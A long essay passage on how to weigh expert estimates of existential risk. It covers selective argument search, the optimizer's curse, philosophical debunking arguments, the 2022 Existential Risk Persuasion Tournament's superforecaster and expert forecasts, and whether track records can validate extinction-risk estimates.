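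Suppose there are 20 independent arguments about the risk of catastrophe. Ten would each multiply the odds by 1.5 and ten would each divide them by 1.5, so a reader who knew all 20 would keep her original estimate. But if the worried community has found eight of its ten arguments and casual critics have found three of theirs, the eleven known arguments multiply her odds by about 7.6 and raise her estimate from 10% to 46%. Yudkowsky's principle that argument screens off authority fails here because the arguments she has seen depend on who searched for them.

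Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often come to think the risk is higher, and took this as a sign of social pressure. One commenter replied that the pressure against taking AI risk seriously is stronger everywhere else. The commenter also argued that because the debate is now old, a tenfold difference in how hard each side searches for arguments matters much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth. This is fair if most of the important arguments are already known. But critics have searched less thoroughly, as the commenter conceded, so they may still have missed some.

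In June 2026, titotal applied the same idea to threats. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the top item in a ranking to be overestimated, because overestimates move items up. In titotal's model, a researcher examines 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law, with threats ten times as dangerous being ten times as rare. Each estimate is wrong by a random factor, and about a third are off by a factor of more than 100. The top-ranked threat is typically overestimated by a factor of about 60,000.

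The result depends heavily on the assumed errors. If the typical error were the factor of 3 that Ord mentions, the same power law would give an overestimate of only about three times. With ten threats instead of 100 and the original errors, titotal gets an overestimate of about 1,000 times. No data support applying the power law to threats of different kinds, and titotal considers this assumption the weakest part of the model. The model also assumes that the researcher reports her raw impressions. She could avoid the curse if she started from the assumption that most threats are tiny and moved only partway toward each impression. titotal found no sign that estimators of existential risk make this correction, and whether Ord's initial impressions were skeptical enough is also a matter of judgment.

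There is some evidence that the errors are large. In a survey reported by titotal, college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and shown examples of rare events. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The respondents were not experts, but no plausible effect of career or temperament would produce a gap that large.

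When titotal's model mixed well-studied threats with speculative ones, whose estimates had larger errors, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. If his errors about AI are much larger than his errors about nuclear war, some of that gap could come from ranking threats by their estimated risk. This is a reason to discount the numbers that rest most on judgment, and it would apply equally if their author had no stake in the subject.

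### Discounts that reward exaggeration

If readers routinely mark down high estimates, estimators have a reason to raise them. In the discussion of Sempere's essay, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote that they found the arguments of people with high estimates persuasive, deferred to them "at a discount", and ended up near 5%. The staff member acknowledged that this discounting probably encourages those people to give more and more extreme numbers.

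Suppose readers divide every estimate by 3. An estimator who believes 10% and wants to convince them of it has to announce 30%. Once readers notice the inflation, they divide by 9 instead, and they take a colleague's honest 10% to mean about 1%. The discount then keeps readers from learning much from either the honest number or the inflated one.

Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it. They suspected that 5% meant "can't rule it out", and asked why the staff member had not chosen 1 in 1,000. Either way, readers can weaken the incentive by discounting only the parts of an estimate that rest on judgment, because an estimator then gains more from finding evidence for a number than from doubling it.

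### Worry before study, or after it

In the example, all 1,000 people were equally able and had considered the question. A defender of the field can reject that assumption. Perhaps the 100 with high estimates are the ones who studied the subject, and they are worried because of what they learned. Most people who study asbestos think it is dangerous, and nobody adjusts their findings to account for people who weren't interested enough to study it. If existential risk is like asbestos, counting each low estimate 20 times would make uninformed opinions outweigh informed ones.

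Under the independence requirement, a defender may not cite a high risk as proof that the experts' worry comes from knowledge, and a critic may not cite a low risk as proof that it comes from temperament. Both can instead check whether people's estimates rose as they studied, which would support the defender, or were already high before they had read anything, which would support the critic. Even in the second case, the worry might be no worse a guide than any other intuition, a point on which Buhler and Chappell disagreed in 2025.

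When someone joined a field is a poor guide to this, since people can read about a subject for years before working on it. Tsimerman was very worried when he entered AI safety, but he may have become worried by studying it. People who start out undecided and then study the question, as Gowers set out to do, are better evidence, but their estimates are useful only if we also hear from those who study it and lose interest. titotal suggests that people with low estimates may leave organizations where everyone else is alarmed. A survey of those who remain would then show a link between study and worry even if studying the risk had persuaded nobody. A fairer test would choose scientists at random, pay them to spend a year studying engineered pandemics, and record everyone's estimate before and after.

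## Buhler and Chappell in 2025: do the causes of a judgment call matter?

Such a trial would show what causes people to worry about engineered pandemics, but not whether anyone should then change their estimate. In March 2025, Jim Buhler and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell disagreed about a version of this question on the Effective Altruism Forum. They were arguing about whether it is good to reduce existential risk, not about how large the risk is, but both answers depend on judgment calls.

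### Buhler's argument

In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (Buhler, 2025), Buhler asks whether preventing human extinction would be good on balance, over the whole future and for every creature affected. Most people assume it would be good. He says the answer depends partly on whether people will keep farming animals that lead miserable lives, whether they will take wildlife to other planets, whether digital minds can feel anything, and whether another civilization would eventually replace ours. Two experts could know every argument on these points and still disagree, because each has to weigh the arguments by intuition.

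Three weeks later, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), Buhler asked where those intuitions come from. People who were hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children, so evolution may have favored hopefulness whether or not it was justified. If that is why some people judge survival to be good in the long run, their judgment is a poor guide to whether it is. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unwarranted because what caused it does not depend on whether it is true.

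Buhler denies that he is committing the genetic fallacy. When arguments settle a question, the source of someone's belief is irrelevant. But he thinks the arguments here are inconclusive and judgment calls decide the matter, so "assessing the reliability of these judgment calls" is more useful than going over the arguments again. He does not claim to have shown that evolution is the right explanation, and he notes that his argument does not support the view that extinction would be good.

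### Chappell's reply

Chappell answered that everyone has to rely on judgment calls. We cannot prove that the universe did not pop into existence five minutes ago, complete with our memories, but we are right to dismiss the idea. If we could keep only the philosophical beliefs whose source we can independently show to be reliable, we would have to give up almost all of them, including the belief that they need such a source.

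Chappell also argued that we cannot tell whether a source of philosophical beliefs is reliable until we have decided which of those beliefs are true. Evolution presumably disposed us to think that pain is bad, and since pain is bad, it led us to the truth in that case. If it is also good for humanity to continue, the evolutionary pressure that Buhler calls unreliable led us to the truth there too.

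Buhler gave the extreme example of Alice, who favors having more children only because that belief helped her ancestors to reproduce, not because of any good reasoning. Surely, Buhler argued, this discredits her belief, even if it happens to be true. Chappell replied that philosophical truths do not cause anything. The badness of pain, unlike pain itself, has no effect on anyone's brain, so every philosophical belief has causes that are unconnected with its truth. If that discredits Alice's belief, it discredits everyone's. All reasoning starts from premises that nobody reached by reasoning. Learning where a premise came from is a reason to look at it again, but Chappell thinks it is reasonable to keep the premise if it still seems right in light of everything else we believe. He called debunking arguments "a sideshow" that should not persuade anyone who doesn't already have equally good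 first-order reasons to change their mind.

Chappell had defended this position earlier against the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined that a hypnotist had flipped a coin to decide whether to make us believe that incest between siblings is wrong or that it is not. If we found this out, he wrote, we could not justifiably assume that our belief was true. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2018) accuses Parfit of the genetic fallacy and replies that we could not simply assume it before we found out either. In both situations, he argues, we should look for reasons, and what matters is whether there are any.

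One of Chappell's readers objected that we would have to use other moral beliefs to look for reasons, and that the same kind of causal story might apply to all of them. Chappell answered that we can test a few beliefs at a time against the rest. He also imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. This Swamp-Euler's proofs would be as good as the real Euler's, even though he got his talent by chance.

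The example is convincing partly because anyone trained in mathematics can check a proof. Parfit's case is harder. Suppose we look for reasons and find equally good ones on both sides, so our belief rests only on a feeling that incest is wrong. If that feeling was evidence, it stops being evidence when we learn that it came from a coin flip. Chappell can reply that the feeling was a starting point, which we should judge by its content. Buhler asked what he and Chappell could still discuss, other than whose judgment calls track the truth, if they had laid out every consideration and still disagreed. Chappell thought there would probably be nothing left to discuss at all. Each could think he had good reason for his view, though perhaps only one would be right, and partly by luck. *Knowing What Matters* (Chappell, 2012) takes a position that fits this answer, that people with the right kind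 of psychology can have moral knowledge.

### Stories about evolution are cheap

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane sets out the structure that such arguments share:

1. Causal premise: X explains why someone believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: that person's belief is unjustified.

Kahane agrees that we should normally examine the reasons for a claim and ignore its author's biography. But he thinks a belief's origin matters most "when reasons have run out" and only an intuition is left to support it. If we then learn that the intuition has no value as evidence, we usually have no reason even to look for another justification. Buhler cites this passage, which is the best support for his claim that he is not committing a fallacy.

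Chappell rejected the step from the premises to the conclusion. Another commenter, Cody Fenwick, accepted that step but saw no evidence for Buhler's causal premise. Many people are intuitively neutral about creating additional happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had strongly favored wanting more such lives. Fenwick found it more plausible that evolution had selected for wanting sex and caring for one's children than for opinions about the far future.

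Buhler thought it "trivially true" that there had been some selection for optimism, and that the real question was how strong it was. Fenwick answered that Buhler had not shown this optimism was heritable, and that anyone can invent a similar story about almost any belief. For example, evolution might have favored pessimists because they notice dangers, or people with no opinion because thinking about the distant future wastes effort. If we can tell an equally good story whether or not evolution produced a belief, the story has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change our minds. Fenwick wanted findings from evolutionary psychology showing that a belief is best explained as a direct product of our evolution. Our sense of special obligation to relatives is a more promising candidate for such an explanation, because researchers have studied ties between kin in many species.

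Kahane also calls the causal premise "an extremely ambitious empirical claim". Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with the truth, so finding one isn't enough to establish the premise. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no objection to relativity. One medical hypothesis traces Karl Marx's ideas about alienation to a painful skin disease that can cause self-loathing. Even if that is right, the disease may have led him to look for good reasons for the ideas and find them.

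Still, Kahane asks for less evidence than Fenwick does. He thinks no particular evolutionary story has to be true, as long as some explanation of this kind is significantly more plausible than one on which the belief tracks the truth. In *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, Hopster (2018) criticizes philosophers who treat the empirical details as unimportant and argues that the best debunking arguments depend on those details.

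Fenwick's standard seems too strict for some cases. If a bathroom scale gives a different weight every time we step on it, we can stop trusting it without knowing what is wrong inside. Similarly, the Cochrane reviewers measured an excess of favorable results in company-funded drug trials before they could fully explain it. But Buhler has neither a record of mistakes nor a tested explanation, and he needs at least one of them.

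A debunking argument can also discredit more than its author intends. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used evolution to cast doubt on the view that we should favor ourselves and our families, while leaving intact a principle of equal concern for everyone. In *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), Kahane replies that if this argument works, we must also give up our belief that suffering is bad. Without that belief, the principle of equal concern would give us little reason to relieve anyone's suffering.

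### Oxford or Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about his own education. In 1961 he chose to do graduate work at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction and Harvard graduates tended to reject it, though both groups had heard the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true purely because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Cohen accepted it, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, and he found this disturbing.

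In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova discusses two ways of dismissing his worry. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could "count it as a piece of luck" that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this would let us ignore even the most damning evidence of our own mistakes. If I learn that someone hypnotized me into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, I should doubt it, just as I should if an atlas says that the capital is Augusta.

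Roger White, in *You just believe that because* (2010), thinks the worry is really about disagreement. Some causes of our beliefs, he points out, are also good reasons for them. If he remembers that Tom's baby is called Owen, the memory both causes and justifies his belief that the baby is a boy. Studying at Oxford is not such a reason. On White's view, Cohen should be troubled by the fact that intelligent people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion. White also considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would have turned them against the distinction if it had. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but he thinks this is because able philosophers can make a persuasive case for the other side.

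Vavova replies that we can have reason to doubt a belief that everyone shares. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, the lack of dissent is no reason to trust what they believe. Johnson had a similar concern about the collider physicists, whose careers might have made them nearly unanimous whatever the danger was.

If White is right, a reader who already knows that able people disagree with Ord about engineered pandemics learns nothing more from how Ord came to his view. Vavova's position implies that the reader might learn something from this even if everyone agreed with Ord.

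### Vavova's principle

Since every belief has some irrelevant causes, Vavova needs a way to tell the harmful ones from the harmless. She proposes the Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim, she must revise her confidence in it accordingly, as far as she can. An independent reason is one that does not rest on the claim itself or on her arguments and evidence for it. Being mistaken includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as having a false belief.

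In her main example, you take part in an experiment and read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you that they do. Then the experimenters tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You now have a good independent reason to doubt your conclusion. You can't justifiably reply that since pets do help and you believe they do, you must have been in the half that didn't see the images. The experimenter can still trust her own reading of the data, because although someone might have shown her such images too, she has no reason to think so.

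We can apply the principle to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Suppose Ord learns that if he had become a virologist, he would have heard the same arguments and arrived at 1 in 3,000. He then has to ask how well philosophers and virologists judge this risk, without relying on his figure or his arguments for it. If he thinks they are equally good judges, he is in Cohen's position and should become less confident. He may keep his estimate if he has separate evidence that virologists underestimate the danger, perhaps because they have research to protect, as Fouchier did. But he must also check that philosophers who write about extinction have no equally strong reason to exaggerate.

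That discovery is imaginary, but Ord has some real evidence to consider. In the survey that titotal reported, people's estimates of the chance of extinction depended heavily on whether they answered in percentages or in odds. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can be precise about such numbers, and it doesn't assume that the risk is high or low. It is not a strong reason in Ord's case, since the respondents weren't experts, and it doesn't show which direction he should move. Vavova allows for this, because we cannot always correct for an influence whose effect we don't know. Ord's most sensible response might be to keep 1 in 30 as his best guess but say that it could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of 3.

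Vavova rejects a stricter principle, on which a person must revise her confidence whenever she lacks good independent reason to think that she is *not* mistaken. This principle would lead to general skepticism. Suppose that all of Cohen's beliefs rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, which would leave him nothing to assess it with. The stricter principle would therefore require him to give up all his beliefs. Vavova's own principle would let him keep them, because he would have no independent reason to think he was wrong.

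### The detective and the Mars robot

Miriam Schoenfield doubts that Vavova can have one principle without the other. In *Deferring to Doubt* (Schoenfield, 2022), a detective works all night on a jewel theft and correctly concludes that Lucy did it. Her partner then tells her that her late-night conclusions have been no better than chance, and she has to decide whether to set her reasoning aside. If she still relies on that reasoning while she decides, the clues point to Lucy, so it seems that she got lucky this time and should keep her answer. If she has already set it aside, she will suspend judgment, but then she has in effect made the decision. Likewise, a skeptic who sets aside all trust in past experience will find no reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Schoenfield concludes that someone who simply wants to believe the truth cannot use deliberation to settle which of these doubts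 to accept.

She suggests that we may resemble a robot on its way to Mars. If the robot's designer thinks it calculates no better than chance when its battery is low, the designer will program it to discard any result it gets in that state. The designer can justify this rule, though the robot could not do so by its own reasoning. A reader deciding how far to rely on Ord is in the designer's position, not the detective's.

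Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) uses probability to explain why the two positions differ. Bayes' theorem can easily account for doubts about an instrument. For example, a woman who is 80% confident that a wall in the next room is red goes in, sees a red wall and becomes more confident. If she then learns that her eyes are right only half the time in these conditions, what she saw has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her credence returns to 80%. The same reasoning applies to thermometers and to testimony, whether from a friend or from a number in a book.

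It does not work so easily for a pilot who doubts her own reasoning because of the altitude. Before takeoff, she thinks that what the gauge readings imply about her fuel does not depend on the state of her brain during the flight. If she then updates by Bayes' theorem, she should stay confident even after learning that she is short of oxygen.

Schoenfield tries treating the pilot's conclusion, "the gauges show that I have enough fuel", as the reading of an instrument. For Bayes' theorem to return her to 50%, she must have started with 50% credence that the gauges support this answer. But if she was that unsure, seeing the gauges should have left her only 50% confident that she had enough fuel. The gauges alone would then support neither answer for her, and if she realizes this, she can't also conclude that they support one.

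Schoenfield's tentative solution is to distinguish the credence a person would give on the spot from the one she would reach after careful thought. On the spot, the pilot has no idea what the gauges imply, and she relies on her more careful thinking as she would on an expert. When she hears about the oxygen, she stops relying on that thinking. She can do this without being uncertain about what rationality requires. If this solution works, Ord can treat his own considered figure much as his readers do, as the output of an instrument that may be faulty.

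### From the value of survival to the chance of catastrophe

Chappell's defense of our judgment that survival is good depends on the claim that philosophical truths cause nothing. Physical facts do have effects. For example, light from an asteroid reaches a telescope, and an astronomer forms a belief about the asteroid's path. If the path were different, she would believe something different.

A future catastrophe is a harder case, because a pandemic in 2080 cannot cause anyone's belief in 2020. But the two can share a cause, just as low air pressure today leads to both today's forecast and tomorrow's rain. The cost of making a virus, or the number of people who would want to release it, can affect both the chance of a catastrophe and a well-informed person's estimate of it. We can therefore ask whether the estimate would have been different if those facts had been different. Parfit asked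 the same question about moral beliefs, and Chappell objected that even if we could change the moral truth, nothing in the physical world would change. That objection doesn't apply here, because changing these facts would change the physical world.

Some of Ord's estimates respond to the facts better than others. If astronomers had found that they were missing many more large asteroids, his asteroid figure would presumably have been higher. If nobody could alter a virus, his figure for engineered pandemics would presumably have been close to his figure for natural ones. But if the danger from engineered pandemics were real but only a tenth as large, it is unclear whether he would have written 1 in 300. Something other than the evidence may have determined which number he chose within a wide range, and that choice is the part of the estimate that a debunking argument can challenge.

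Parfit's hypnotist shows how much such an argument can change an estimate. Suppose the evidence supports 1 in 30 and 1 in 3,000 equally well, and a coin flip made an estimator settle on 1 in 30. Chappell would advise her to look for reasons, but she has already used them all. When she learns about the coin, she should give the two figures equal weight, which makes her estimate about 1 in 59. That is roughly half her original figure and still 50 times as high as 1 in 3,000. If the coin had landed the other way, learning about it should have raised her estimate from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 59.

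Debunking is in some ways easier for estimates than for values. Kahane notes that evolutionary debunking arguments assume some truths about value don't depend on our attitudes. People dispute that assumption, but whether a virus kills everyone clearly doesn't depend on our attitudes. Chappell's point that we must decide what is true before we can judge a source reliable is also much weaker for estimates, because we can compare someone's past predictions with what happened without first agreeing on the risk of catastrophe. However, skill at ordinary predictions may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

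Estimators cannot appeal to evolution for reassurance either. Kahane assumes that natural selection made our senses reliable about the physical world, and people who misjudged the distance to a predator tended to leave fewer children. But nobody's ancestors survived because they could tell a 1 in 30 chance of extinction from a 1 in 3,000 chance, so natural selection has not trained our intuitions about such numbers. This does not show that those intuitions are too high or too low.

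Part of Chappell's objection still applies. Every estimate relies on assumptions about how to get from evidence to a probability, such as how far the future will resemble the past. Facts about what evidence supports may be as causally inert as facts about what is good. If a critic rejects Ord's figure because Ord can't independently prove that his basic assumptions are reliable, the critic is using the stricter principle that Vavova rejects. That principle would also rule out the critic's own estimate of 1 in 10,000 and the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow.

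Fenwick's demand for evidence applies equally to estimates of catastrophe. A critic could say that evolution made us too fearful, because running from a harmless shadow is less dangerous than ignoring a predator. An admirer of Ord could reply that evolution made us complacent about disasters that none of our ancestors saw. Both stories sound plausible, but neither is a reason to change the 1 in 30 estimate without evidence about how people reach these numbers. Oostrom had much better grounds for discounting company-funded trials, because she had traced most of the gap to unpublished results.

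## The 2022 forecasting tournament: can a track record show whom to trust?

A reader who can't find out how people arrive at such numbers can still check how their earlier predictions turned out. If it rained on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gave a 30% chance, her next forecast deserves some trust, regardless of who pays her or why she took the job. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, brought together people with good forecasting records and specialists who knew more about the dangers, and asked both groups how likely humanity was to die out.

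### Superforecasters and specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier tournaments by predicting elections, protests and prices unusually well, mostly no more than two years ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the setup. Participants first made forecasts alone. Next they discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read other teams' conclusions. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining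 them.

It is hard to reward accuracy on a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback comes so slowly. For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside to pay accurate forecasters later. For longer questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. The theory is that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to think carefully about the question. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, those paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on short-run questions as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people offered no reward. FRI also gave prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. But it mainly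 reports participants' stated estimates of their own beliefs, and it offered no reward for those.

The table shows the median estimates for 2100. Extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Cause | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts on that risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
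|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% (all experts) | 9% |

The experts also gave higher figures for catastrophe, 12% for AI and 20% for all causes.

FRI left engineered diseases out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, but it asked about them in a survey afterwards. As Hadshar reports in a summary written with FRI, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, while Ord puts the existential risk from them at 1 in 30. Ord's broader definition and later end date (2120) can't explain the gap. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance to an engineered disease killing a tenth of humanity, which is a quarter of the chance Ord gave to something far worse.

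### Four months of argument

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summed up the debate with the words "Few minds were changed." Estimates moved most on AI, where the experts' fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubted that persuasion caused all of this change, since participants were also reading the news.

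He recalled a typical exchange in which an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that Ord was one random philosopher and that his opinion was not evidence. This reply was too strong, because testimony is evidence, even if sometimes weak.

Participants offered more mundane explanations for the stalemate. Experts and superforecasters had already been working on the tournament for months when they met, and they were not required to keep posting. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, waited more than a week for comments, and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind it. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

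In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially where nobody would ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. A skeptic can cite this overestimate without violating the independence requirement, because comparing two sets of answers is enough to establish it. But someone can misjudge how worried others are and still be right about AI.

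The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. According to Karger, they spent 50 to 100 hours on the question and came to understand each other's arguments well, but hardly converged. They also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

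### Which background should count?

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a reason to favor each group. Superforecasters have shown they can judge ordinary political and economic questions accurately. But if AI is changing quickly, perhaps only people who work on it know enough to judge it.

The experts in the table gave almost the same figure as the superforecasters for asteroids and other natural causes, where both groups could work from past rates. This is evidence against the common complaint that the experts exaggerate every small risk. Karger had expected them to give higher figures than the superforecasters for every risk. A general tendency to exaggerate small risks therefore doesn't explain why the groups differ on AI and nuclear war.

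Selection affects both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may be more worried than superforecasters in general. But the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Selection affects newer surveys too. The median estimate from the February 2026 summit on existential security was 25%, about four times the tournament experts' 6%, though it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

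Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, is one possible way to choose whom to trust. In both groups, the people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24% in the top fifth and 3% overall, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom many of them had been discussing forecasts for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. So a high score may show only that someone knows how superforecasters tend to answer.

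The economist Matt Clancy, who was studying whether scientific research does more good than harm, got very different results depending on which group's estimates he used. Karger advises readers who still need a figure to run the calculation with both groups' estimates. If the decision is the same either way, it doesn't matter whom we trust, and if it changes, we should be less confident in it. He would not assume that the truth lies between the two estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

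### The questions that resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In September 2024, Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected mixed results, with the experts perhaps ahead on AI. That was a good forecast, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

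Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
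| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How much this favors the experts depends on whether we count the four outcomes as separate surprises or as one. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. But that assumes the outcomes are independent, and all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If we count them as one surprise, the ratio is closer to that of the average probabilities, 24.6% to 9.7%, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a real but modest advantage for the experts.

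Experts on climate technology made the opposite mistake. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, compared with a factor of 32 for the superforecasters. Specialists expected faster progress than generalists in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Someone who trusts the AI experts because of the first table should therefore ask whether they foresaw something about AI or just share a specialist's optimism about technology.

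Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. For short-run questions, consulting many forecasters matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

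FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Weighting participants by their accuracy so far would therefore barely change the tournament's estimates, so the track record can't help a reader choose between 0.38% and 3%. This doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to carry over to questions about extinction.

A survey that FRI ran after the tournament allows a rough correction for the superforecasters' error about AI progress. Superforecasters who answered it had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When FRI asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070, they gave 1% for human extinction by 2100. The experts went from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters' only mistake was to expect AI too late, correcting it raises their estimate about fourfold, which is still well below the experts'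 estimate. An arrival long before 2070 might raise it further. But most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and a mathematics benchmark provides little evidence about that.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI with general human-level abilities exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

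### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such track record could show who is good at estimating extinction risk. They ask us to imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million. The question is how many forecasts it would take to show that F is the better forecaster.

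Forecasting tournaments commonly use one of two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If G says 1% and nothing happens, the Brier penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so G's mistake barely affects an overall score that includes ordinary questions.

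The calculation has three steps, and the sizes are approximate.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| G's average loss on events with a true probability below 1% | 0.01 | 0.01² |
| The same loss averaged over all events, since only 1% of them are that rare | 0.01² = 1 in 10,000 | 0.01³ = 1 in a million |
| Forecasts needed before the loss stands out from luck (1 ÷ loss²) | 100 million | 1 trillion |

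The last step squares the loss because luck averages out slowly. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard error of √(0.1/N). Making that error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

The arithmetic is sound, but the number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the setup. If F and G forecast the same events, luck affects both and mostly cancels, so about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Also restricting the test to events with a true probability below 1% would reduce that to about 1,000. Gross errors are even easier to catch. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if G's figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the same rule to laboratory infections. Ordinary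 tournaments include very few questions like this, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the records we have, but a test built for the purpose could do much better.

Their argument also shows only that overestimates can go undetected, not that anyone makes them, because G overestimates by stipulation. Underestimates can go undetected in a short record too. If 50 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 61% probability that none will, and a forecaster who said 0.1% for each will then outscore one who correctly said 1%. The rule that predicts no change did well in the tournament partly for this reason.

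Narayanan and Kapoor add other considerations to get from "undetectable" to "probably too high". One is that people worried about AI are more likely to enter the field. Another is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about an event that then happens, which they think pushes uncertain forecasters toward the top of their range. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the score rewards the average of the range. But the average is the right answer. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%, so a score that rewards her for doing so does not inflate her forecast.

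They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of justifying their numbers. That is a reasonable standard for governments to apply before they limit what people may do. But a reader who just wants to know how likely a catastrophe is has no such reason to consider errors in only one direction.

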